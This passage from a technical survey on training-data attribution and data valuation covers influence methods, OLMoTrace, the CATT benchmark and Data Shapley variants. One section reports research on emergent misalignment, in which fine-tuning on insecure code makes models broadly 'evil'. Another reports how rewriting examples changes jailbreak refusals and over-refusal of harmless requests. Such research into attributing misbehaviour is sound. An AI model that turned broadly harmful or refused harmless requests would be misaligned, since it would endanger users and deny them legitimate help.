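BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but the text TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability more. It even had a larger effect than the annotated sentences. The paper concludes that the documents that state a fact can differ from those that influence the answer.

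The table is good evidence for that conclusion, but weaker evidence that TrackStar finds the original causes. A single extra training step shows what would change the finished model. If the model has already learned a fact well, a sentence stating that fact has a small gradient, even if it contributed a lot earlier in training. The evidence is also weaker because the step resembles the gradient calculation that TrackStar uses to choose examples.

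The number of candidates can greatly change the result. TRAK's MRR was 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query, as in the earlier benchmark, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates.

Many of the passages TrackStar ranked highest seem to have made the answer more likely without stating the fact. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a political scientist also named Alemayehu, and the model may have predicted the city from the name. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. In all, 62% of the top-ten passages matched at least part of the answer's name. Others were noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a 1990s nostalgia podcast.

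The top passages also helped explain wrong answers. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for 28.5% of these TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the benchmark's answer was "comedian".

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model solves mathematical problems by retrieving answers it has read. They used EK-FAC to score the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model received 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for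 the larger one. The answer to a mathematical problem almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents.

The influential documents for mathematics often demonstrated a procedure, for example with a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to have a similar influence on the others, whereas each factual question mostly had its own set of documents. Checking whether a document contains the answer is the wrong test here, since a model can calculate (7 − 4) × 7 without having read "21" next to that problem.

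The two studies' results on model size seem to conflict. TrackStar's top-ranked examples contained the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, while Ruis and colleagues found the answer in top-ranked documents less often for the larger of their two Cohere models. But only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both Cohere models, so the questions may account for the difference. Ruis and colleagues ran removal tests of their scores only on fine-tuning data, where deleting the top-ranked documents lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones.

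### OLMoTrace: matching text without estimating influence

Checking whether a model's words appear in its training data doesn't require estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for text that matches a model's output. It finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. The search relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, finding a phrase in a corpus of a trillion tokens takes only about 40 comparisons.

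A verbatim match between an output and a training document proves that the text was in the training data, which no influence score can do, but it doesn't show that the document affected the output. The model might have produced a common phrase even if that page had not been in its training data.

Exact matching also misses text that the model has altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that of the study's own system.

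### Retraining without a grammatical construction or a fact

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen published a content test that uses retraining to establish where a model learned something. For each property, such as a grammatical construction, they trained one model on all the training sentences and another on only the sentences without that property. They kept the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence scores for those items pointed to the removed sentences.

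The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. To pass a factual test, a model had to rate the correct answer as the most likely option in three differently worded statements.

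The researchers computed scores with K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature. Each training sentence's score is its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, so anything the two test sentences have in common cancels out. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property. The table gives the best result among the three methods for the largest models.

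| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy without the property | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
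| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

The 86% is less impressive than it looks because the filtered model still got 91.3% of the items on "there" right, so the figure comes from fewer than 90 of the 1,000 test pairs. Constructions with "there" are also common, so they are easier to find by chance. K-FAC was the most accurate of the three methods on all four constructions, TrackStar was the most accurate on facts, and GradSim was the weakest.

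BM25 had a precision of 100% on reflexive pronouns, where looking for "himself" is enough. It tied with the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other properties. For facts, the subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage because it cancels the words that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" share. Only the country names remain, so a sentence about France scores about as well as one about Paris and France. BM25 improved substantially when it used only the correct sentence.

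Most of the other top-ranked examples for the grammatical tests were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", they included sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", which also link a pronoun to the gender of the subject. For tests of words that need a negation, some examples contained only a negation and others contained only such a word.

For facts, the Wikipedia sentences in K-FAC's top ten were mostly partial matches. Only 19% mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these also contained one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Between 4% and 9% expressed the right relation but with a different answer, for example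 by naming another country's capital.

Counting all of these as errors is too strict. To create the filtered model, the researchers removed sentences that mention both entities, as well as sentences that mention only one if that entity was fairly rare. Both kinds of sentence may have helped the model learn the fact, but only sentences with both entities counted as correct in the precision figures. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Dai and colleagues, who used influence functions to find indirect evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena. Deleting the most influential sentences that lacked the construction lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number at random, so at least some of these partial matches affect what a model learns.

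The experiment is less conclusive for facts than for grammar. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, and only 52 facts in the mixed text and 261 in Wikipedia met the condition that the full model got them right and the filtered model got them wrong. The researchers trained each model once and shuffled the data differently for the full and filtered versions, so some of those answers may have changed from right to wrong by chance.

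### CATT: invented facts, repeated and surrounded by distractors

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which changes one feature of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on facts found nowhere else. In one task, each new token stood for a function that always returns the same value. The training documents described each function in styles such as a tutorial, a test file or a cheat sheet, but never used the wording of the test question ("The output of f(67) is"). In the other task, fictional rules assigned objects to one of two queues based on a single property, such as whether a suitcase was torn.

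Each fact appeared in between 1 and 50 documents. For a fact with N documents, recall is the fraction of them ranked in the top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. Yu and colleagues then added single-line distractors that used the format of the test question and gave the same answer for a different function. With these in the data, TRAK's recall was close to zero for any number of documents, and EK-FAC's also fell. On the rules task, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because the function names and the properties in the rules are distinctive words.

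This test checks whether the scores find documents with the relevant content, so low recall doesn't prove that they were wrong about the effect of removing a document. When 50 documents teach the same function, deleting one has little effect, and a distractor that puts the right answer in the right format may make that answer more likely. But Yu and colleagues recovered nearly all of the documents by changing how they calculated the scores, so the gradients did contain the information needed to find them.

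The first change concerned the loss. As described earlier, the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks the gradient of any token the model predicts with confidence. The reason is a short calculation. Let p be the probability of the correct token. Cross-entropy is −log p, and its derivative with respect to p is −1/p. The negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], has the derivative −1/[p(1 − p)]. Both losses depend on the model's parameters only through p, so the gradient of each is its derivative multiplied by the same gradient of p. Dividing one by the other gives

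gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

Suppose a document contains the answer to the query and an arbitrary product name, and the model now predicts the answer with a probability of 0.98 and the product name with a probability of 0.10. Cross-entropy multiplies the answer's gradient by 0.02 and the product name's by 0.90, so the product name gets 45 times the weight. In one document about a routing rule, the highest-scoring tokens under cross-entropy were the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the highest-scoring tokens were the words for the outcome, and the document ranked 12th.

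The second change was to average only the highest token scores in each document, usually the top ten. Documents in the function task have more than a hundred words, and only a few of these give the function's value, so averaging every score adds a lot of noise. The table shows the recall of a plain dot product of gradients, with distractors and 50 documents per function.

| Tokens counted | Cross-entropy | Log-odds |
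|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised recall, averaged over all versions of the data, by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for the dot product.

Because the model trains with cross-entropy, a token has little effect on it once the model predicts that token confidently. The model wasn't yet confident when it first learned the fact, so a score based only on the finished model misses the token's earlier contribution. Using log-odds may partly restore it.

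The retraining test mentioned earlier, on Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark of real facts, supports the new loss. At the largest number of deletions, removing the documents that the original version of TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8%, while removing those the log-odds version ranked highest lowered it by 40%. With both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the dot product. Counting only the top ten tokens made little difference in this test, at most six points in either direction. The right number of tokens seems to depend on the data, and in practice nobody has a list of correct documents to help choose it. CATT tests only single-token answers, so it doesn't show how well the changes work for longer responses.

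### Scoring a concept instead of one answer

The choice of query can also lead attribution to the wrong examples. Someone who wants to know why a model gives harmful advice might use one harmful response as the query, but the scores will reflect everything in that response, including its topic and wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the response with a measure of the concept itself. They represent a trait such as "evil" by a direction v in the model's internal activations, which a simple classifier can find. If a(q) is the activation on query q, the score of a training example z is

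∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This version of the influence function estimates how training on z changes the strength of the concept, instead of the probability of particular words.

In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The training examples that ordinary influence functions ranked highest involved legal terms, tax relief and food, while those that Concept Influence ranked highest involved slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

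Kowal and colleagues also ran removal tests on data that causes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its responses were. On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of the data sometimes produced a worse model than training on all of it.

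Scoring each example by the dot product of its activation with the concept direction v needs no gradients. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The dot product worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when it didn't, as with incorrect solutions to maths problems.

On a real collection of conversations, this simple method did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the dot product rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Both fine-tuned models have very low "evil" scores, so the improvement is small in absolute terms. The method also gets this result by finding conversations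 that contain the concept, which doesn't require estimating what each one taught the model.

### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the top-ranked examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared ways of changing the same top-ranked examples. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question with no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by influence on abstention, then selected the 2.5% expected to encourage it most and the 2.5% expected to discourage it most. They retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses, while keeping the order of the data fixed.

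Deleting or doubling the selected examples had unstable effects, which were no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples' responses worked much better. The models abstained more often when the new responses declined to answer, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

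Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The table shows some of the results for the examples that should most encourage refusal. Higher is better in every column. WildJailbreak and HarmBench test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and XSTest tests whether it avoids refusing harmless ones.

| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
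|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Weight doubled | top-ranked | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Weight doubled | random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewritten to refuse | top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
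| Rewritten to comply | random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Doubling the top-ranked examples slightly lowered the model's scores on the two tests of harmful requests, and so did deleting them. Deleting random examples lowered the test scores more. If the attribution scores predicted the effects of reweighting, doubling the top-ranked examples would have increased refusals and deleting them would have reduced them. Rewriting the same examples as refusals had a clear effect on WildJailbreak, but the model also refused many more harmless requests.

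The scores therefore helped identify examples that a developer could change to teach the model new behaviour, but this doesn't show that the original examples were responsible for the original behaviour. Some of the examples that most discouraged abstention were unanswerable questions with confident answers, and it isn't surprising that replacing those answers teaches a model to abstain. Choosing examples by how strongly the model's activations represented unanswerability worked about as well as influence scores for reducing abstention, but much less well for increasing it, probably because many of the examples chosen this way already contained abstentions.

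MAGIC predicted the effects of deleting 1% of a fine-tuning dataset with an LDS of 0.97, so EK-FAC's approximations may partly explain the weak effects of deletion. Luo and colleagues also measured how often a model abstains, whereas the influence scores estimate changes in the probability of given responses. The effect of deletion also depends on the dataset. In the experiments by Kowal and colleagues, half of the examples taught the harmful behaviour, and removing enough of them left the model little to learn it from. In an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, many other examples can teach a model when to decline, so it may still learn most of this after 2.5% of the data is deleted.

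## Data Shapley: averaging a data point's contribution over subsets

Leave-one-out scores undervalue training examples that repeat each other. Data Shapley, a data valuation method that Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, addresses this by also measuring what an example adds to smaller training sets, which contain fewer of the examples that repeat it. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) developed the same idea in parallel in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, while building a market in which analysts would pay patients for their medical records.

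The players in this game are data sources. A source can be one example, one patient's record or everything a hospital supplies. The value V(S) of a set S is the test performance of a model trained only on S. The data Shapley value φᵢ is the average change in V when source i is added to the set, over all orders in which the sources could be added.

### Four axioms and a worked example

The argument for using this average is that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

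| Axiom | In symbols | What it demands of data |
|---|---|---|
| Null player | If V(S with i) = V(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 | Data that never changes performance has no value |
| Symmetry | If V(S with i) = V(S with j) for every S that excludes both, then φᵢ = φⱼ | Interchangeable data has equal value, whoever supplied it |
| Additivity | φᵢ(V + W) = φᵢ(V) + φᵢ(W) | The value for two tasks together is the sum of the values for each |
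| Efficiency | φ₁ + … + φₙ = V(all data) − V(no data) | The values divide up the whole gain in performance |

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, supply records for a model that chooses between two diagnoses. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no data, 0.7 with A, 0.6 with B, 0.5 with C, 0.8 with A and B, 0.8 with A and C, 0.6 with B and C, and 0.9 with all three. The table shows how much accuracy each hospital's records add, for each order in which the three can join.

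| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.4, the total gain in accuracy. The leave-one-out values are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5 because they count 0.1 twice. A and C produce that part of the gain only together, so removing either one loses all of it.

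The same example shows why the axioms allow only one answer. The accuracy is 0.5, plus 0.2 if A is present, plus 0.1 if B is present, plus 0.1 if A and C are both present. Additivity lets us divide each gain separately. For each gain, the null player axiom gives nothing to the hospitals not involved, symmetry gives equal shares to those involved, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the gain. A therefore gets 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, B gets 0.1 and C gets 0.05. Any V breaks down into terms like these, some of which may be negative, so the axioms always determine the values. Lloyd Shapley proved this theorem in 1953 (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, 2022).

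Ghorbani and Zou listed only the first three axioms and wrongly stated that these determine the values up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out also satisfies all three. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) describes the whole family of rules that satisfy them, which game theorists call semivalues. Of these, only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency. Rescaling the leave-one-out values to 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08 would make them add up to 0.4, but Jia and colleagues prove that this generally breaks additivity, because the scaling factor changes with the performance measure.

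### Random orders and early stopping

Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n data points, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the points instead. For each order, they train a model on the first point, then on the first two, and so on, and record how much each addition changes performance. The average change from adding a point, taken over many orders, approaches its Shapley value.

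Performance tends to level off as the training set grows, so Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley stops working through an order once the score is close enough to the score with all the data. It assigns zero contribution to every remaining source in that order. The tolerance is based on how much a model's score varies across resamples of the test set. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 points, small enough for exact calculation, the estimates had correlations of 0.984 to 0.995 with the true values. On larger ones, training on only the first quarter of each order gave results with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those from the whole order.

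Sampling still takes a great deal of training. For every estimate to be within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

(r² / 2ε²) × log(2n/δ)

orders, where r is the width of the range of possible changes in performance. Each order takes up to n trained models. For 1,000 points, r = 1, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 53,000 orders, or 53 million models. Even that error is too large to be useful. If 1,000 points share a gain of 0.4, their average value is only 0.0004. The formula covers the worst case, and early stopping helps, but anyone who needs accurate values for single points in a large dataset faces a similar problem.

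Two other estimators need less training. Ghorbani and Zou's Gradient Shapley trains a model on one example at a time, in random order, and records the change in performance after each update, so each order takes only one pass through the data. For logistic regression on 1,000 artificial points, its values correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with those from the slower method. For photographs of flowers and images of clothing with some wrong labels, the correlations were only 0.57 and 0.62.

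Jia and colleagues' group testing method trains one model on each of many random subsets. Each result helps estimate the difference in value between any source in the subset and any source outside it. The method then uses the efficiency axiom to convert these differences into values. For the same total error, the number of models it trains grows in proportion to n(log n)², compared with n² log n for random orders.

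### An exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test example by a vote of the K training examples closest to it. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple exact formula for the Shapley values for this classifier.

Take K = 1 and number the training examples from the closest to the farthest. Let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 if not, and let V be 1 when the closest example present has the correct label. The farthest example matters only if it joins first, which happens in one order out of n, so

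φₙ = cₙ / n

Now compare two examples next to each other in the list, i and i + 1. Exchanging one for the other can change the prediction only if none of the i − 1 closer examples is present. Under the Shapley weighting this has a probability of 1/i, so

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁) / i

This formula gives the values in the earlier TokenShapley example: 1/3 for the farthest entry, 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 for the middle one and −1/6 + 1 = 5/6 for the closest. A larger K changes only the fraction, and because Shapley values are additive, we can average the results over a test set.

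The time for each test example grows as n log n, and *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) points out that most of it is spent sorting the examples by distance. Jia and colleagues ran the method, now called KNN-Shapley, on up to 10 million points, and it was up to a thousand times faster than sampling. If closer neighbours get more votes, the time for their exact method grows as n to the power K. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) replaced the performance measure with one that better reflects how these classifiers perform. With the new measure, the method took no more time and was better at finding wrong labels on most datasets.

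According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), some researchers recommend KNN-Shapley as the most practical method for large datasets. But it measures how much data contributes to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the values can be quite different for other models. Ghorbani and Zou calculated how much the records of 22 British health centres contributed to predicting ten cancers. The centres' values under a nearest-neighbour model had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with their values under logistic regression, and 0.42 with those under a random forest (a collection of decision trees). Using KNN-Shapley to divide payments for a different kind of model would therefore be hard to justify.

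### Finding wrong labels and noisy data

Ghorbani and Zou first tested data Shapley on data they had deliberately mislabelled. They changed the labels of 600 of 3,000 messages in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 clothing images, then inspected the examples in order from lowest value to highest. They found most of the wrong labels early in all three datasets. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well on the flowers, where the model was a logistic regression, but only about as well as random inspection on the other two.

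They also added white noise to 100 of 1,000 images of dogs and fish. As they added more noise, the average value of the noisy images fell relative to that of the clean ones.

Data can have a low value without being faulty. In the health centre data, Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham, patients with and without the disease didn't differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this unusual sample explains the negative value, though they didn't test this. Jia and colleagues found that value also depends on the test set. Images altered to fool a classifier became more valuable as training data when the test set contained more such images.

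Kwon and Zou made a broader comparison on 15 datasets in which they had changed 10% of the labels. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the wrong labels and raises few false alarms. Data Shapley and KNN-Shapley both averaged 0.41, while leave-one-out averaged 0.18. A specialised method for finding label errors, which doesn't compute data values, scored 0.42. Data Shapley is therefore much better than leave-one-out at this task, but someone who only wants to find wrong labels has little reason to do the extra computation it requires.

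### Efficiency and noise: Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

The null player axiom seldom applies in machine learning, because few examples leave performance unchanged in every subset. Additivity is convenient when V is an average over test examples, such as accuracy. Efficiency is the most disputed of the four axioms in this field. It matters for dividing a fixed payment, but many users only need a ranking, and doubling every value violates efficiency but doesn't change the ranking. Dropping efficiency leaves a choice among the semivalues, which differ in how much weight they give to subsets of each size.

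Data Shapley gives every subset size the same total weight. Kwon and Zou argue that this makes the values too noisy, because one more example barely changes a model trained on many others. In their experiments with 200 examples, mislabelled examples clearly contributed less than clean ones when added to small subsets, but the two groups were indistinguishable when added to subsets of more than about 150.

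Beta Shapley gives more weight to small subsets. As described earlier, the Shapley value is the area under a curve that shows a source's expected contribution when each of the others is present with probability t. Beta Shapley multiplies the curve by a weight proportional to

tᵝ⁻¹ (1 − t)ᵅ⁻¹

before taking the area. Setting α and β to 1 gives data Shapley, and raising β moves the result towards leave-one-out. With α = 16 and β = 1, the average t is 1/17, so a typical subset contains about 6% of the other data. This version had the highest average F1 score in the comparison above, at 0.46.

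With this version of Beta Shapley, the values don't have to add up to the total gain. If three identical sources together produce a gain of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Beta Shapley value of 8/9, so the Beta Shapley values add up to 8/3. The sources are still correctly ranked as equal, but these values can't be used directly as shares of a payment.

Wang and Jia's Data Banzhaf addresses the noise from randomness in training. In their test with 20 CIFAR-10 images, described earlier, Banzhaf rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.038 for Shapley rankings.

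They explain the difference with a safety margin. Suppose that, for every subset size, adding source i improves performance by at least τ more on average than adding source j. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise in V that could erase or reverse the ranking of i above j. They measure noise as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all subsets. With 20 sources, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf, the largest for any semivalue. There are about a million subsets, so an error of size e in every subset gives a total noise of about 1,024e. The Banzhaf ranking can therefore withstand any pattern of errors smaller than τ/2 per subset.

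The Banzhaf value has this advantage because it weights all subsets equally. The Shapley value gives a weight of 1/20 to the single set containing every other source, so random variation in one training run can change the result.

The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. As with ContextCite's weights, one can estimate it by comparing the average result over random subsets that include source i with the average over those that don't. Each trained model is used in the estimate for every source, so the number of models needed to keep all the estimates within a given error grows only as log n. Wang and Jia prove that this estimator works for no other semivalue.

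More stable rankings didn't always find more wrong labels. Wang and Jia trained neural networks on 13 datasets, changed 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values as mislabeled. Data Banzhaf had the best F1 score on six datasets, data Shapley on three, a version of Beta Shapley on three and leave-one-out on one. Data Shapley had a slightly higher average score (0.35) than Data Banzhaf (0.33). Data Banzhaf beat data Shapley on the four largest datasets, but it scored only 0.16 to 0.22 on them, where random flagging would score about 0.10.

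### Symmetry when data is copied, derived or arrives in order

Symmetry requires an original and its copy to have equal values. Suppose a fourth hospital in the earlier example copies A's records, and the copies add nothing when A is present. A's value falls from 0.25 to about 0.117, and the copier gets the same. C's value rises slightly, to 0.067, because it now has two possible partners. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a company that duplicates an entire dataset can claim half of the dataset's value.

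Their alternative, asymmetric data Shapley, puts the sources into ordered classes, such as originals before copies, or January's data before February's. It averages only over orders that respect the classes. Each class then gets exactly the gain it adds to the classes before it:

total value of class k = V(classes 1 to k) − V(classes 1 to k − 1)

When the originals are in the first class, the copier gets 0, and A, B and C keep their values of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. For augmented data, such as rotated versions of existing images, putting the originals first measures what the new versions add to them.

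The value of C's records depends on when they arrive. They are worth 0 if they arrive first, but 0.1 if they arrive just after A's. This is the right way to value them for someone deciding whether to buy C's data next, but it seems an arbitrary way to reward the hospital for its work.

Ordered classes also can't describe every pattern of reuse. One company may derive its images from A while another derives its images from B, with no relation between the two. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, allow any set of such links, as long as they don't form a loop, and exclude every order in which a derived source comes before its origin. Each source also has a weight λ, which makes less trusted or riskier sources likely to join later. The probability of each permitted order is proportional to the product, over all positions t, of

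λ(source in position t) × mₜ / (sum of λ over Mₜ)

Here Mₜ is the set of sources among the first t that no other source among the first t derives from, and mₜ is its size. If all the weights are equal, every factor is 1 and every permitted order is equally likely. If two identical sources have weights of 1 and 9 and no link between them, the one with weight 9 joins second 90% of the time, so it gets a tenth of the credit. The values still satisfy efficiency, because the gains in any single order add up to the total.

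Lee and colleagues tested this with eight providers of 100 images each, including one that copied images from other providers and one that copied images and changed their labels at random. On handwritten digits, ordinary data Shapley gave the copier too much credit, while excluding impossible orders made the copier's value negative. Raising the copier's weight lowered its value further. But the researchers had told the method which data was copied. In a real market, someone would first have to identify the copied data, and a copier would have an incentive to hide it.

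The links may also be uncertain or contradictory. For example, voters may prefer model X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, penalise orders that violate such preferences instead of excluding them. With equal individual weights, an order's probability is proportional to e^(−β × total strength of the violated links). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary Shapley value, and a very large β enforces the links as far as possible. The researchers say that no further test can settle which β is correct, and recommend reporting how the values change with β. The original axioms were meant to give a single fair answer, but here the answer depends on judgements about priority that can't be derived from the data.

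### The value of one dataset among many

What happens to the Shapley value of a whole dataset as more owners contribute data? Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one owner's dataset fixed and add others drawn independently from the same population of owners. For a total of I owners, they prove that

φᵢ ≈ (nᵢ / n̄) × cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

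where nᵢ is the size of the dataset and n̄ is the average size. The signal cᵢ measures how the dataset's composition differs from the population's, counting only differences that affect performance. It is negative if the difference makes performance worse.

The formula follows from an approximation. A dataset that joins k others makes up about nᵢ/(k × n̄) of the combined data, so it shifts performance by about that fraction of cᵢ. The Shapley value averages these shifts over all values of k. For a dataset of twice the average size with a signal of 0.1, the formula gives 0.010 with 100 owners and 0.0015 with 1,000. With 100 owners, the dataset's leave-one-out effect would be about 0.002, because leave-one-out measures only the shift from joining all the other datasets, which is the smallest.

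The sum in the formula grows like log I, so the value shrinks in proportion to (log I)/I. An estimation error that is acceptable with 100 owners may therefore exceed the value itself with 1,000. Under the paper's assumptions, random sampling is guaranteed to keep the relative error small if the number of sampled orders grows faster than I²/(log I)². The formula's approximation error is of order 1/I, so its relative error falls only as 1/(log I). If a dataset has exactly average composition, its signal is zero and the formula gives no useful estimate of its value.

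These results assume that performance depends smoothly on the average composition of the combined data. Two training sets with the same composition would then give the same performance even if one were a thousand times larger, which is unrealistic for most machine learning. The results also assume that the owners are drawn independently, which rules out copying. Tamine and colleagues have tested the formula on artificial data that met their assumptions, but not yet with trained models. In those tests, which used up to 3,500 owners, the estimates from three standard estimators moved closer to the formula's values as the number of owners grew.

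## Data Shapley for language models without retraining

Data Shapley requires training models on many subsets of the data and measuring their performance, which is impractical for a large language model. Researchers have therefore defined other cooperative games, whose payoffs can come from the steps of one training run, a few fine-tuned models or examples placed in a prompt. The results are still called Shapley values, but they measure something different in each game.

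### One small game per training step

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, treat every update as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The payoff of a subset S is the amount by which the loss on a validation example v would fall if the update used only S:

Uₜ(S) = L(v, θₜ) − L(v, θₜ − η × sum of ∇L(z, θₜ) over z in S)

Here θₜ is the model's parameters before step t, and η is the learning rate divided by the batch size. (The paper uses the change in loss, so its signs are reversed.) Because Shapley values are additive, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values in the separate games. Its value is zero for any step whose batch doesn't include it. Wang and colleagues call the result In-Run Data Shapley.

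A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, but there is no need to try them all. A small update changes the loss almost linearly, so

Uₜ(S) ≈ sum over z in S of η × ∇L(v, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

Adding z raises this sum by the same amount whichever examples are already in S. Averaging over all orders therefore changes nothing, and the Shapley value of z is

φ(z) = η × ∇L(v, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

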